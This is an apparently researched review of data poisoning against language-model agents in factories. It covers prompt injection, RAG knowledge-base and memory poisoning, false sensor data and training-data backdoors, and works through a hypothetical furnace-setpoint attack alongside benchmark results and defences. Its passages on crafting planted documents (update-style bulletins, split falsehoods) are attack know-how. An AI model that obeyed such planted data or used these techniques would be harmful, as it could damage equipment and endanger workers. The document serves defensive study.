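# Data poisoning of language-model agents in industrial automation

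## Language-model agents in factories and what counts as poisoning

Data poisoning of an industrial agent means planting false or malicious data where the agent will later read it or its model will be trained on it. An agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text in response to input) that repeatedly reads data about its surroundings, chooses an action and calls software tools to carry it out. Manufacturers and researchers have begun testing such agents for working with factory data, planning maintenance and production, and, in some trials, controlling machines. An attacker who cannot reach the machines may still be able to insert data that the agent will read, such as a service report, a log entry or a temperature reading. How much the attacker gains depends on where in the factory the agent gets its data and what it may do without human approval.

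Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that run physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and counterparts in six other countries, always uses "safety" to refer to physical harm to people or property. It uses "security" to refer to whether information and the systems that hold it stay confidential, intact and available. Poisoning is a security breach that, in a factory, could lead to physical harm.

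### The layers of a plant

In a factory, a pump circulates cooling water while sensors measure the water's temperature and the vibration of the pump's bearing. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that directly runs the machine, reads the temperature many times a second and adjusts the pump's speed to hold the temperature at a setpoint, the target value that someone has chosen. The PLC runs a fixed program that does not process natural language.

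Operators monitor and control the plant through a supervisory system (SCADA), which collects values from many controllers, raises alarms and lets operators change the setpoint. A database called the historian records the plant's measurements and events, and a manufacturing execution system tracks each order through production. Further up, on the company's business network, planners decide which orders to run next week and when to take the pump out of service to replace its bearing. They use historian trends, inspection reports, the manufacturer's manual and the notes technicians leave when they close a job.

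The Purdue model, a still widely used numbering scheme, puts sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs at level 1, SCADA at level 2, the historian and the manufacturing execution system at level 3, and business systems at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, predictive models, which learn from past measurements to forecast a failure or flag an odd reading, typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant network.

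That distance from the machine gives limited protection. A vibration reading passes through the PLC, the SCADA system, the historian and an export before it reaches a planning agent, and someone could change it at any of those points. Changing the historian's copy does not affect the pump; it only gives the planner, or the planner's agent, a wrong picture of the bearing. If someone falsifies the reading at the sensor, the error reaches every layer above it. Much of the text an agent reads, however, enters at the top, so no check on the plant network will catch a wrong figure in a supplier's manual.

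### How an agent reads and acts

Most agents run a version of the same loop, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in power grids, robotics and other demanding fields. The agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or calling a tool, and updates its memory with what happened. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition.

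On each pass, the model bases its decision on its context, which is all the text and numbers it receives for that decision. The context includes the user's request, the operating instructions, sensor values, pages from a manual and the results of earlier tool calls. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate over the iterations and that some actions have irreversible effects. A false value that enters the context on one pass can therefore affect the next tool call, and then the memory.

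CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Researchers who study poisoning therefore run each attack many times and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked trials that end in the outcome the attacker wanted. Researchers define that outcome separately for each study, so rates from two studies are seldom directly comparable.

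*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how far such a loop can reach into a factory. It describes a system, built at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, that places up to five wooden blocks on a plate. A hexagonal conveyor carries the plate between six stations: one dispenses plates, two insert blocks, and the other three handle inspection, recycling and delivery. The team modelled the setup on a small physical demonstration lab but ran every experiment in simulation.

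Two standards connect the language model to the stations. OPC UA is a communication standard for industrial equipment. A machine's OPC UA server lists the machine's data and functions in a typed form, and other software can call the functions, which the standard terms methods. Here the methods include moving a plate one step along the belt, inserting a block from a given magazine and inspecting a plate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Each station has its own MCP server, a small program that gives the model a tool's name, a description and the form its inputs must take. Only the MCP server stores the machine's network address, and it turns the model's choice into an OPC UA call, so an engineer who replaces a station has to change only its MCP server. This also means that the model's only information about a machine function comes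 from the description, apart from what its designers write into its standing instructions.

In each pass through the loop, a state tracker, which is an ordinary program, updates a snapshot from the messages that stations publish when they finish a job. The snapshot records where each plate is, which belts are occupied, which blocks remain and what the last inspection found. Another program uses the current state to work out which actions are physically possible and removes the rest from the model's list of tools, so the model cannot, for instance, call for the inspection of a plate that nobody has loaded. The snapshot goes in front of the prompt. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, the MCP server makes the call, and the station's completion message starts the next pass. Input accounted for 92 to 98% of the text that the models processed.

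Köhle and colleagues compared three arrangements: one agent in charge of everything, a central orchestrator that delegates to specialist agents, and specialists that message one another as peers. They gave each arrangement nine production tasks and ran each task ten times, using Gemma4:31B, an openly available model, on a local workstation. The single agent and the peers solved 93% of runs on average and the orchestrator 87%. Routine orders gave almost no trouble. The differences came from three faults that no station announced:

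| Fault (simulation, 10 runs each) | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assembly station holds only defective blocks | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| An assembly station reports success but places nothing | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| A belt segment reports a move but the plate stays put | 40% | 100% | 50% |

Nobody attacked this system, so its solve rates don't measure resistance to poisoning. But the last two faults are false reports from a machine, which is close to what an attacker would produce. The agents recovered when they could check the false report against accurate information, such as an inspection result or the snapshot. Without the snapshot, the single agent's success rate fell from 93% to 88% overall and from 40% to 20% on the faulty belt. The drop on the faulty belt is a difference of only two runs out of ten, so it is weak evidence that the snapshot helped there.

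An attacker who could forge the stations' completion messages would corrupt the snapshot, so the model would lose its truthful source. The forged messages might also corrupt the list of permitted tools, since both depend on the tracked state. In the peer arrangement, a message from another agent enters the model's context where a user's request would go, with the sender's name in front. These are inferences from the design, which Köhle and colleagues tested only against faults.

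### Advice, dispatch and control

Their agents commanded machines directly, so they had more authority than a planning assistant on the business network. Poisoned data can do more harm when an agent has more authority, so it is useful to distinguish three degrees of authority.

An agent may be limited to giving advice. For example, it reads the vibration trend, concludes that a bearing is wearing out and recommends a replacement. A person then decides whether to replace it, so poisoned data does harm only if that person believes the agent's conclusion. This human check provides real protection, but it may weaken with use. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

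An agent may dispatch work by opening the maintenance order itself, reserving the part and moving the pump's production jobs to another line. This commits people and equipment, though it changes no controller. If false data makes a healthy bearing look worn, the agent takes the pump out of service unnecessarily, but the technician will probably notice on opening it. If the data instead hides real wear, the agent opens no order, no technician inspects the pump, and it runs until it fails.

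An agent may also write setpoints or commands, as in the simulated factory. The only remaining barriers are then technical ones, in the controller or between it and the agent. For physical plants, Köhle and colleagues themselves propose a more limited role, in which the agent would write a production program and test it in simulation, and a human engineer would approve the program before it ran on hardware. The agent would then be giving advice again, in the form of code.

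SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed industrial organisations for its *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI systems already in operation, 26% can send data or commands back into the control system, most of them through the cloud. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could.

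The uncertainty arises because such a system typically joins an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and the SANS report found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. According to Help Net Security, an attacker who compromises the command path could push a setpoint beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or change it faster than the process can absorb, which would cause an unplanned shutdown or a safety trip. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checks between the AI and the controller, but a plant can hardly apply them if it does not know that the AI can send commands.

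SANS asked about "AI", which covers the predictive models at levels 0 to 3 as well as language models, so these percentages don't show how many language-model agents hold write access. The number could be far smaller. Help Net Security gives no sample size. The survey also had a commercial sponsor, and a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor, was to present the results alongside Hoffman.

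A Takepoint Research survey asked specifically about agents, but ones that defend plants against intruders rather than run them. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 16.2% of respondents had such agents in a pilot or proof of concept and 5.0% had them in production. Only 11.9% had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect the physical process, safety systems or plant uptime. Nozomi and its co-sponsor BlastWave both sell OT security, which is a reason for some caution. However, the 11.9% figure is consistent with the quarter of SANS deployments whose owners could not say what the AI was able to do.

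### The types of poisoning

In machine learning, data poisoning traditionally meant tampering with the examples from which a model learns. An agent also takes in data after training, on every pass through its loop, so the term now has to cover tampering with that data too. A drifting sensor or an out-of-date manual may cause the same wrong decision as poisoned data, but this is not poisoning because no attacker introduced the error. A user who types a harmful request directly into the agent is not poisoning its data either.

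| Type | What the attacker alters | When it acts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Data the agent reads, such as a work order or log entry, by hiding instructions in it | During a task, when the agent follows the instructions as if its user had given them | While the text stays in the context; it can act again whenever the agent rereads the item |
| Knowledge-base poisoning | A manual, procedure or record in the store from which the agent retrieves passages | Whenever a question brings up the altered passage | Until someone corrects or removes the document |
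| Memory poisoning | The agent's long-term memory, by getting a malicious entry stored there | In later tasks that retrieve the entry | Until someone deletes the entry |
| False data injection | Measurements, so that a controller, estimator or agent holds a wrong belief about the plant | As soon as the system reads the value | While the falsification continues, though false values may remain in the historian |
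| Training-data poisoning | Examples from which the model learns | After training, sometimes only when a chosen trigger is present (a backdoor) | Until the owner retrains or replaces the model |

The types overlap in practice. An attacker who gets into the knowledge base can hide an instruction in a manual, which is indirect prompt injection through a stored document, or can change a single tightening torque. A filter that searches for suspicious commands will miss the wrong torque because it contains no instruction, and an agent that passes it on is working as intended.

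False data injection is the only type that doesn't need a language model, since it also deceives ordinary controllers. *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* (2025) covers it together with the related replay attack, in which an attacker records genuine readings and sends them again later. For example, a safe temperature recorded in the morning can hide overheating in the afternoon. Because every replayed value was once correct, it will pass a check that it falls within the normal range.

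Falsified data can also change from one type of attack to another. CISA lists readings from field devices among the data that engineers use to train predictive models. Falsified readings are false data injection while they are live. If the historian keeps them and engineers later retrain a model on its contents, they become training-data poisoning, perhaps without any further effort from the attacker.

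Free text poses a particular difficulty because reading it is a large part of the reason for using a language model. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026), a review of how language models might fit into factory control, finds the case for a language model stronger the less structured the input is, and gives maintenance logs and work orders written in ordinary language as examples. It also gives a sensor log and a work order description as examples of where the instructions in an indirect prompt injection might hide. A plant that stopped its agent from reading free text would lose much of what it wanted the agent for.

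### The gap in research

Evidence about these attacks comes from real industrial data, physical mock-ups, simulations and other fields, such as office software. A high attack success rate against an email assistant shows that a technique works on language models, but not whether it would get through a plant's data systems or past its operators and controllers. Tests in settings closer to a factory would give better evidence of that.

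Few language-model agents are used in factories. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt searched the literature from January 2022 to August 4, 2026, and tabulated how ready nine works were for manufacturing use. None of the nine addressed prompt injection, and none had run on a physical shop floor. Eight used only simulation, and the ninth used small tabletop robots that formed patterns as a swarm, which is not a manufacturing task. None of the manufacturing works reported formally verifying that a language model's output was safe before executing it. None retrieved documents to ground the model in the current state of its factory, so knowledge-base poisoning could not have arisen in them.

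The finding is narrow. Five of the nine works concern factory scheduling, and one of those contains no language model. The other four deal with supply-chain negotiation, energy trading, general test environments and the robot swarm. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt do not claim to have covered every database. They chose works in which a language model takes part in control or coordination, and left out generic manufacturing chatbots and retrieval systems. The excluded systems are close to the advisory tools one would expect at levels 4 and 5, where CISA places most language models, so the review provides little evidence about whether anyone has tested such tools.

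Köhle and colleagues cite work by Zhao and others that put language-model agents on a physical shop floor, with one agent for each machine. *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* tested agents against false data injection, replay and two other attacks in a simulated smart factory. Those agents read temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A separate anomaly detector screened the readings first, and the language model assessed them once the detector had flagged something unusual. A false reading that the detector missed might therefore never have reached the language model, so the test measured the detector at least as much as the agent behind it.

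## How poisoned data becomes a wrong decision

A poisoned item can affect a machine only if it reaches the model's context, changes the model's decision, and leads the agent to issue a command or recommendation that a person or system carries out.

In a hypothetical plant, a furnace bakes a protective coating onto metal parts. The recipe calls for 200 °C, plus or minus 5 °C, and the furnace can safely run from 150 to 230 °C. An agent looks up the temperature for each batch and writes the setpoint to the furnace's PLC. An attacker wants the agent to request 225 °C. This is within the furnace's safe range but above the recipe's, and it would make the coating brittle.

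### From a stored document to a hot furnace

Suppose the attacker forges a bulletin from the coating's supplier, giving 225 °C as the baking temperature for a new formula, and gets it into the knowledge base. The bulletin may sit there for weeks before it has any effect.

When a batch arrives, a program searches the knowledge base for passages about that coating and puts the closest matches into the agent's context. If the bulletin isn't among them, the attack fails for that batch. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, treats this retrieval as an optional step in the agent's loop, so some agents would never receive the bulletin.

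The model then has to interpret a recipe that gives 200 °C and a more recent bulletin that gives 225 °C. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injected instructions, explains that text from sources with different levels of trust reaches the model as a single sequence and passes through the same layers. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, but the architecture doesn't force the model to give the recipe more weight. The model may report the conflict to an operator, or it may reasonably conclude that the newer document replaces the older one.

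In that case, the agent plans to heat the furnace to 225 °C, load the parts, bake them and inspect them. It turns the first step into a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values the tool needs (its arguments), here the furnace number and the temperature. In a system built like the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues, an MCP server would then pass the call to the machine. Their program for removing impossible actions from the tool list would presumably keep this one, because the furnace can reach 225 °C.

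Finally, the PLC heats the furnace unless something prevents it. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn access to a PLC into sustained physical impact, cautions that access doesn't guarantee a physical effect, because control logic, feedback and protection systems can all intervene. But a protection system designed around a 230 °C limit would not stop the furnace from reaching 225 °C.

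Because every step has to succeed, the attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the search finds the bulletin for half the batches and the model accepts it in half of those, a quarter of the batches go wrong. Experiments that place poisoned text directly in the context skip the early steps, so their attack success rates measure the risk once the text has reached the model.

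### Orders and false facts

The forged bulletin contains no command. The attacker could instead have hidden in it an instruction to ignore the recipe and heat the furnace to 225 °C. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) treats these as separate attacks. In prompt injection, the planted data includes an instruction to call a tool or perform a task. The paper uses the term data injection when there is no such instruction and the attacker relies on the agent trying to do what its user asked.

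An order planted in the data works only if the model obeys someone other than its user, and developers can train models to resist that. A false fact can work even when the model obeys its user. The user told the agent to bake each batch at the supplier's current temperature, and as far as the agent could tell, it did, so making the model more obedient to its user wouldn't help.

The planted statement may not have to be false. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eighteen models judge medical evidence and computer code, then added one sentence to each case, meant to be accurate but to cast doubt on a link between the evidence and the right conclusion. With up to ten attempts per case, they overturned on average 55% of the correct answers from proprietary models and 80% of those from models that anyone can download. The attacker knew the right answer in advance,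 and the tests did not cover industrial automation. In a factory, an attacker might add a true note that a technician replaced a bearing in spring, so that the agent dismisses this month's rising vibration.

Filters designed to catch injected orders would miss such statements, just as they would miss a wrong torque in a manual. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* notes that a detector may be responding to attack wording or to content that resembles an instruction. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes a filter that extracts only the data the agent needs, in the expected format, and removes words that trigger actions. The false 225 °C would pass this filter because the agent needs a temperature and the value is in the expected format. The paper also notes that such data often needs logical validation, which could stop a baking temperature of 2,250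 °C but probably not a false one within the furnace's working range.

Filters can also remove too much. Manuals and work orders consist largely of commands, so a filter that removed every command would remove legitimate procedures. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that the same sentence can be an injection or a legitimate instruction, depending on what the user asked for. For example, if a procedure includes a step to drain a tank before opening its hatch, an agent summarising the procedure should report that step, while an agent carrying out the procedure should follow it.

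### Data flow and control flow

Kim and colleagues classify data injection by what the planted data influences. In an unsafe data flow, the planted data reaches a tool's argument or the agent's final answer. Their example is an agent that searches for news and emails a summary. The user chose both actions, but whoever wrote the news page controls part of the email. Similarly, the agent that read the forged bulletin was already going to set a temperature, and the attacker supplied the number.

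In an unsafe control flow, the data determines what the agent does next. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. An attacker has written the guide, which leads the agent to a malicious program. The agent runs that program because the user told it to follow the guide. In the furnace example, an operator might ask only why a low-temperature alarm keeps returning. A forged explanation in the alarm log attributes the alarm to heat escaping through a worn door seal and lists raising the setpoint by 25 °C as the usual remedy. The agent may then raise the setpoint to fix the problem, although the operator asked only for an explanation.

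The difference affects which protections work. If designers fix the list of actions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered, the log entry can't add a setpoint change. The attack through the bulletin still works, because the setpoint change was already on the list. Chang and colleagues point out more generally that checking the names and order of tools cannot establish that the arguments are correct. *Trust No Tool* (2026), a benchmark for agents that receive untrustworthy output from their tools, therefore evaluates whether the final combination of tool and parameters is safe, given everything that happened before it.

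Tracing the number back to its source is also difficult. Engineers can tag untrusted input in ordinary software and follow it through the code, but every part of a language model's context can influence its output. Kim and colleagues note that measuring this influence typically requires inspecting the model's internals, which most commercial services don't allow.

An attacker can also use an instruction to change only an argument of the agent's action. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice with a hidden instruction to report a total of $50 instead of $500. The agent still summarizes the invoice as its user asked, so a check on its actions finds nothing unusual.

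### What poisoning can corrupt

The resulting decision can go wrong in five ways. The examples below are invented.

| What the attacker corrupts | Factory example |
|---|---|
| The goal | A planning agent has the task of keeping scrap low. Text hidden in a supplier's message redirects it to use up that supplier's stock first, whatever the quality. |
| The belief about the plant | A forged shift-log entry records a tank as empty. The agent sends a cleaning crew to a full tank. |
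| The order of steps | An altered changeover procedure puts restarting the line before flushing out the old chemical. |
| The argument of a command | The agent is right to order grease for a gearbox, but takes the part number from an altered parts list. |
| The choice to act or call a human | A false note describes a pressure alarm as harmless and already reviewed. The agent clears the alarm and alerts nobody. |

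One corruption often causes another. If an operator has told an agent to call when the pressure passes 6 bar, a false reading of 5.8 bar corrupts the agent's belief about the pressure, so the agent doesn't call. This is particularly damaging because the operator might have noticed the other errors. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) gives a similar illustration, without measurements, in which a model trained on poisoned data plays down turbine overheating alerts during routine diagnostics.

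The order of steps is vulnerable to poisoned data even when a filter limits the model's tools. In the single-agent version of Köhle and colleagues' factory, the model's standing instructions set the order of assembly, inspection and delivery, while a separate program removes only physically impossible actions. Delivering an uninspected plate is presumably possible, so the program would probably not stop the model if poisoned text led it to skip the inspection.

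Wang and colleagues tested several of these corruptions on tasks from outside industry, in which the agent's next action depends on data it finds while working. Their attacks switched the tool, altered an argument, faked the fact that an if-else rule depended on, distorted a calculation, or abused a document that the user had told the agent to follow. They tried eight defences with GPT-4o mini. The strongest defences almost eliminated tool switching and the abuse of trusted documents, but made little difference to altered arguments, faked facts or distorted calculations. Wang and colleagues explain that these defences check whether an action is allowed, but cannot verify the reasoning that led to it. One of the strongest also blocked so much legitimate work that its utility score fell below 0.3. A newer model might resist more of the attacks, but a defence that checks only permissions would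 still be unable to verify the agent's reasoning.

### Four ways to reach 225 °C

The forged bulletin gives the furnace agent the figure of 225 °C directly. With the forged alarm explanation, the agent reaches the same temperature by adding 25 °C to the recipe's 200 °C to make up for an imaginary heat loss. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that run IT systems in a similar way, by manipulating the telemetry (automatic measurements and logs) that those agents read.

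A falsified thermometer can produce the same request without any text. Suppose the PLC controls the furnace using a thermometer in the wall, while the agent watches another one among the parts, and the two normally agree. The attacker makes the parts thermometer read 25 °C low. Parts at 200 °C now appear to be at 175 °C, so the agent raises the setpoint by 25 °C, to 225 °C. Once the furnace settles, the parts are at 225 °C but their thermometer shows 200 °C, so the correction appears to have worked.

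The effect of a false temperature reading depends on which thermometer the attacker falsifies. If the wall thermometer reads 25 °C low, the agent correctly requests 200 °C but the PLC heats the parts to 225 °C, so the language model does not contribute to the error. If the agent also uses the forged bulletin, it requests 225 °C and the parts reach 250 °C, which is 20 °C over the equipment's limit even though the request was within it.

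A false memory can give an agent both a wrong setting and a reason not to check it with anyone. For example, an attacker might plant an entry in the agent's long-term memory saying that operators approved 225 °C for a coating on three earlier batches, after parts baked at 200 °C came out soft. The agent retrieves the entry for the next batch, adopts the temperature, and may treat it as already approved. Chang and colleagues warn that an agent may treat a stored malicious rule as trustworthy, regardless of who supplied it. Removing the original source may not stop the agent from following the rule.

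All four requests look identical when they reach the MCP server, with the same tool, furnace and number. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need a record of what was in the model's context when it made the decision.

### What changes when the output is physical

Nothing restores an overbaked coating, whereas backups can reverse a good deal of the damage done through office software. Some office actions are also irreversible, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots and vehicles, notes that the same action can have drastically different consequences in different physical states. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to move forward, which may be safe in open space and catastrophic near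 a cliff. Similarly, a request for 225 °C might be harmless in an empty furnace. Whether to allow the request therefore depends on the state of the plant, which a false reading conceals.

Effects can also appear late. The coating might pass inspection but flake off in use months later, after the plant has baked many more batches at the wrong temperature. Shorter delays can make the agent overcorrect. If the parts take an hour to warm up and the agent checks them every ten minutes, it may raise the setpoint several times for the same shortfall.

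Ma and colleagues describe how errors build up around the loop and how individually safe steps can add up to unsafe behaviour. A rule that allows changes of up to 5 °C would permit five increases of 5 °C, which take the furnace from 200 to 225 °C. Their examples are mostly robots and vehicles, so applying both points to a furnace is an analogy, but a furnace also has a feedback loop and responds slowly.

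The altered plant then produces new data for the agent to read. Once a batch has run at 225 °C, the historian contains a genuine record of it, and an agent that searches past settings a week later will find a precedent for the wrong temperature. Deleting the forged bulletin won't delete that record, and a check for forged data won't flag it.

### Poisoning and ordinary error

Language models can also make mistakes without any attacker, and a wrong setpoint spoils the batch either way. Köhle and colleagues' best arrangements failed in 7% of runs with no attack. Huang and colleagues report that rewording a command from picking up a ball to grabbing it can change how a robot behaves. CISA lists process models that drift over time among the risks of AI in industrial plants. An engineer might not be able to tell from one spoiled batch whether an attacker was responsible, and a safeguard that blocks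 a bad setpoint works regardless of the cause.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 which of three colour codes belonged to an item, and allowed it to abstain. When no record named the item, the model abstained in all 36 trials. When a tool result contained a false code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. A label marking the record as unchecked didn't help, as the model still gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials. When the task announced the records in advance, the model gave the false code in 117 of 120 trials.

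The errors followed the planted record, so whoever wrote the record largely chose the error. The study was small and tested one model on an artificial task. The model had no other source, so using the record was arguably sensible. The drop from 14 to 7 also shows that an attack may not have the same success rate when it is repeated.

Asking twice is a common safeguard against ordinary error, but it is weaker against an error that repeats. Suppose a plant acts only when two agents agree. If each agent erred independently in 7% of cases, both would err together in about 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07), and they might still make different mistakes. The real figure would probably be higher for two copies of one model, which tend to share weaknesses. But if both agents read the forged bulletin, they could agree on 225 °C every time. Discussion may not help either. In a stress test by Hu and colleagues, debate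 among several agents raised the team's error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%.

An attacker can also choose a mistake that does serious harm. Ordinary errors are spread across everything an agent does, and many of them, such as a badly worded report, do little harm. The furnace attacker chose 225 °C because 207 °C might do little harm and 240 °C would exceed the equipment's limit. The same bulletin could affect every furnace that uses the coating, all in the same week. A plant's normal error rate is therefore a poor guide to its potential losses from an attack.

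Bronder also ran a version in which the model could check the code with an independent tool. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a false code. Bronder ran this test separately and with different instructions, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. The check worked because the tool's answers were correct and didn't come from the planted record. A furnace agent that checked the forged bulletin by searching the same knowledge base might find the bulletin again.

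## Poisoned documents, manuals and messages

The forged bulletin reached the furnace agent through a search of the knowledge base. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a model answers from passages that a search has found. It lets an agent use manuals and maintenance records that its model never saw in training.

### How a search chooses its passages

Before anyone asks a question, a program divides the stored documents into passages. An encoder, which is a separate and usually much smaller model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the program scores every passage against it. A common score is cosine similarity:

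similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator corrects for their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The program puts the k passages with the highest scores into the context, and the model answers from them. In most of the experiments below, k is 5 or 10.

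Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question about the coating's baking temperature has the vector (3, 4). The genuine recipe, at (4, 3), scores 24/25, or 0.96. A cleaning schedule, at (4, −3), scores 0. The forged bulletin, at (5, 12), scores 63/65, or 0.97, so it ranks above the recipe. The score measures only how well a passage matches the question, regardless of who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

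Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search must rank it among the top k results, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. They treat the second condition as met if the model gives that answer with only the planted passage in its context, because such a passage is also more likely to work alongside others. The two conditions can conflict, since a passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no answer.

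### From five planted passages to one

The experiments on this kind of attack test question answering, mostly with general-knowledge questions. An attack counts as successful when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. None of the experiments involved plant documents, or an agent that could act on the answer by changing a setpoint.

Zou and colleagues started this line of research. In one test, they took a knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine texts and added five false ones for each question they targeted. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. The simulated attacker knew the questions in advance but could not read the knowledge base, query the model or inspect the search program.

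The size of the knowledge base gave little protection because a planted passage competes only with genuine passages on the same subject. If the search returns five passages and the attacker has planted five close matches, all five results can be planted ones.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested thirteen attacks under a common set of conditions, mainly on GPT-4o mini. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of questions from the same collection, Natural Questions. They think the rate was probably lower because they used a different model, as the one used in 2024 is no longer available. They then made the attacker's task harder by adding more passages with the correct answers.

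| Attack (question answering, Natural Questions) | Original collection | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, search program unknown to the attacker | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Hidden instruction, search program known to the attacker | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, in its stronger version | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct passage for each question, so the planted text had little competition. In the larger collections, it found several correct passages, and the model tended to follow them. An industrial plant's documents may be more like the original collection. The tightening torque for a particular gearbox might appear in only one manual, and document control often aims to keep a single authoritative copy.

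The same benchmark covered seven defences. A filter that looks for statistically unnatural text reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%. The best defence, TrustRAG, combines filtering with other checks and reduced the rate to 5%, with 68% of answers correct. That result is for one collection, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues conclude that even defences of this kind only partly solve the problem.

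Planting five passages on one subject is conspicuous, and an attacker may get only one chance to add a document. CorruptRAG, the attack that held up best in the table, comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which limits the attacker to one planted text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same limit. Its planted document reads like an update: it acknowledges the established answer, gives an invented reason why it no longer holds, and claims that several authorities support the new one. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set and the model. When Lu and colleagues restricted PoisonedRAG to one document, it succeeded on only 22% to 46%.

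This matters for factories because many genuine documents have the same form. Service bulletins replace earlier figures, and an agent that ignored them all would keep using withdrawn settings. It is therefore hard to identify a false bulletin by its style.

However, Lu and colleagues' test conditions favoured the attacker. They used four small models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and ran each main test once. They also didn't search the full collections. For Natural Questions, they added 100 planted passages to a knowledge base of only 115 to 127 genuine ones, so almost half the passages were planted. The test with MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages. The search returned a planted document for 66% of those questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. This suggests that the main obstacle was getting a planted document retrieved, and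 that the attack usually succeeded once the document was in the context.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack from September 2026, which splits the falsehood between two passages. One passage makes a false claim about something other than the subject of the question, and the other wrongly equates the two. In a factory, one planted document might give 225 °C for a different coating, while another says that the two coatings are now the same product. Neither gives the wrong temperature for the coating in question, so a filter that examines passages one at a time has little to find. The model combines the two passages and draws the false conclusion itself.

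With two planted passages among the ten in the context, the attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 88.0% of Natural Questions and 90.3% of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. When a defence screened passages by how the model distributed its attention among them, the attack still succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions, compared with at most 16.7% for the rival attacks.

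The attacker in this experiment could submit questions to the target system and adjust the passages based on its answers, with up to 25 tries per question. In a plant, this access would probably require an insider or a stolen account. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable, which they attributed to better reasoning. A weak model might fail to connect the two passages.

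### Removing passages that agree too closely

*GuardRAG*, a defence published in October 2026, looks for groups of planted passages. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) noticed that passages written to support the same false answer tend to have very similar vectors. Their program retrieves ten passages instead of five, discards near-copies and sorts the rest into clusters. It scores each cluster of three or more passages by its size, how tightly it is packed and how closely it matches the question. It then deletes the highest-scoring cluster before any passages reach the model.

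They tested it against two versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack, POISONCRAFT, each with five planted passages per question. The comparison below uses the version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker doesn't know the search program, and the ranges cover three question sets.

| Model (question answering) | Attack success without a defence | With GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23–40% | 0–8% |
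| Llama 2 13B | 77–87% | 2–8% |

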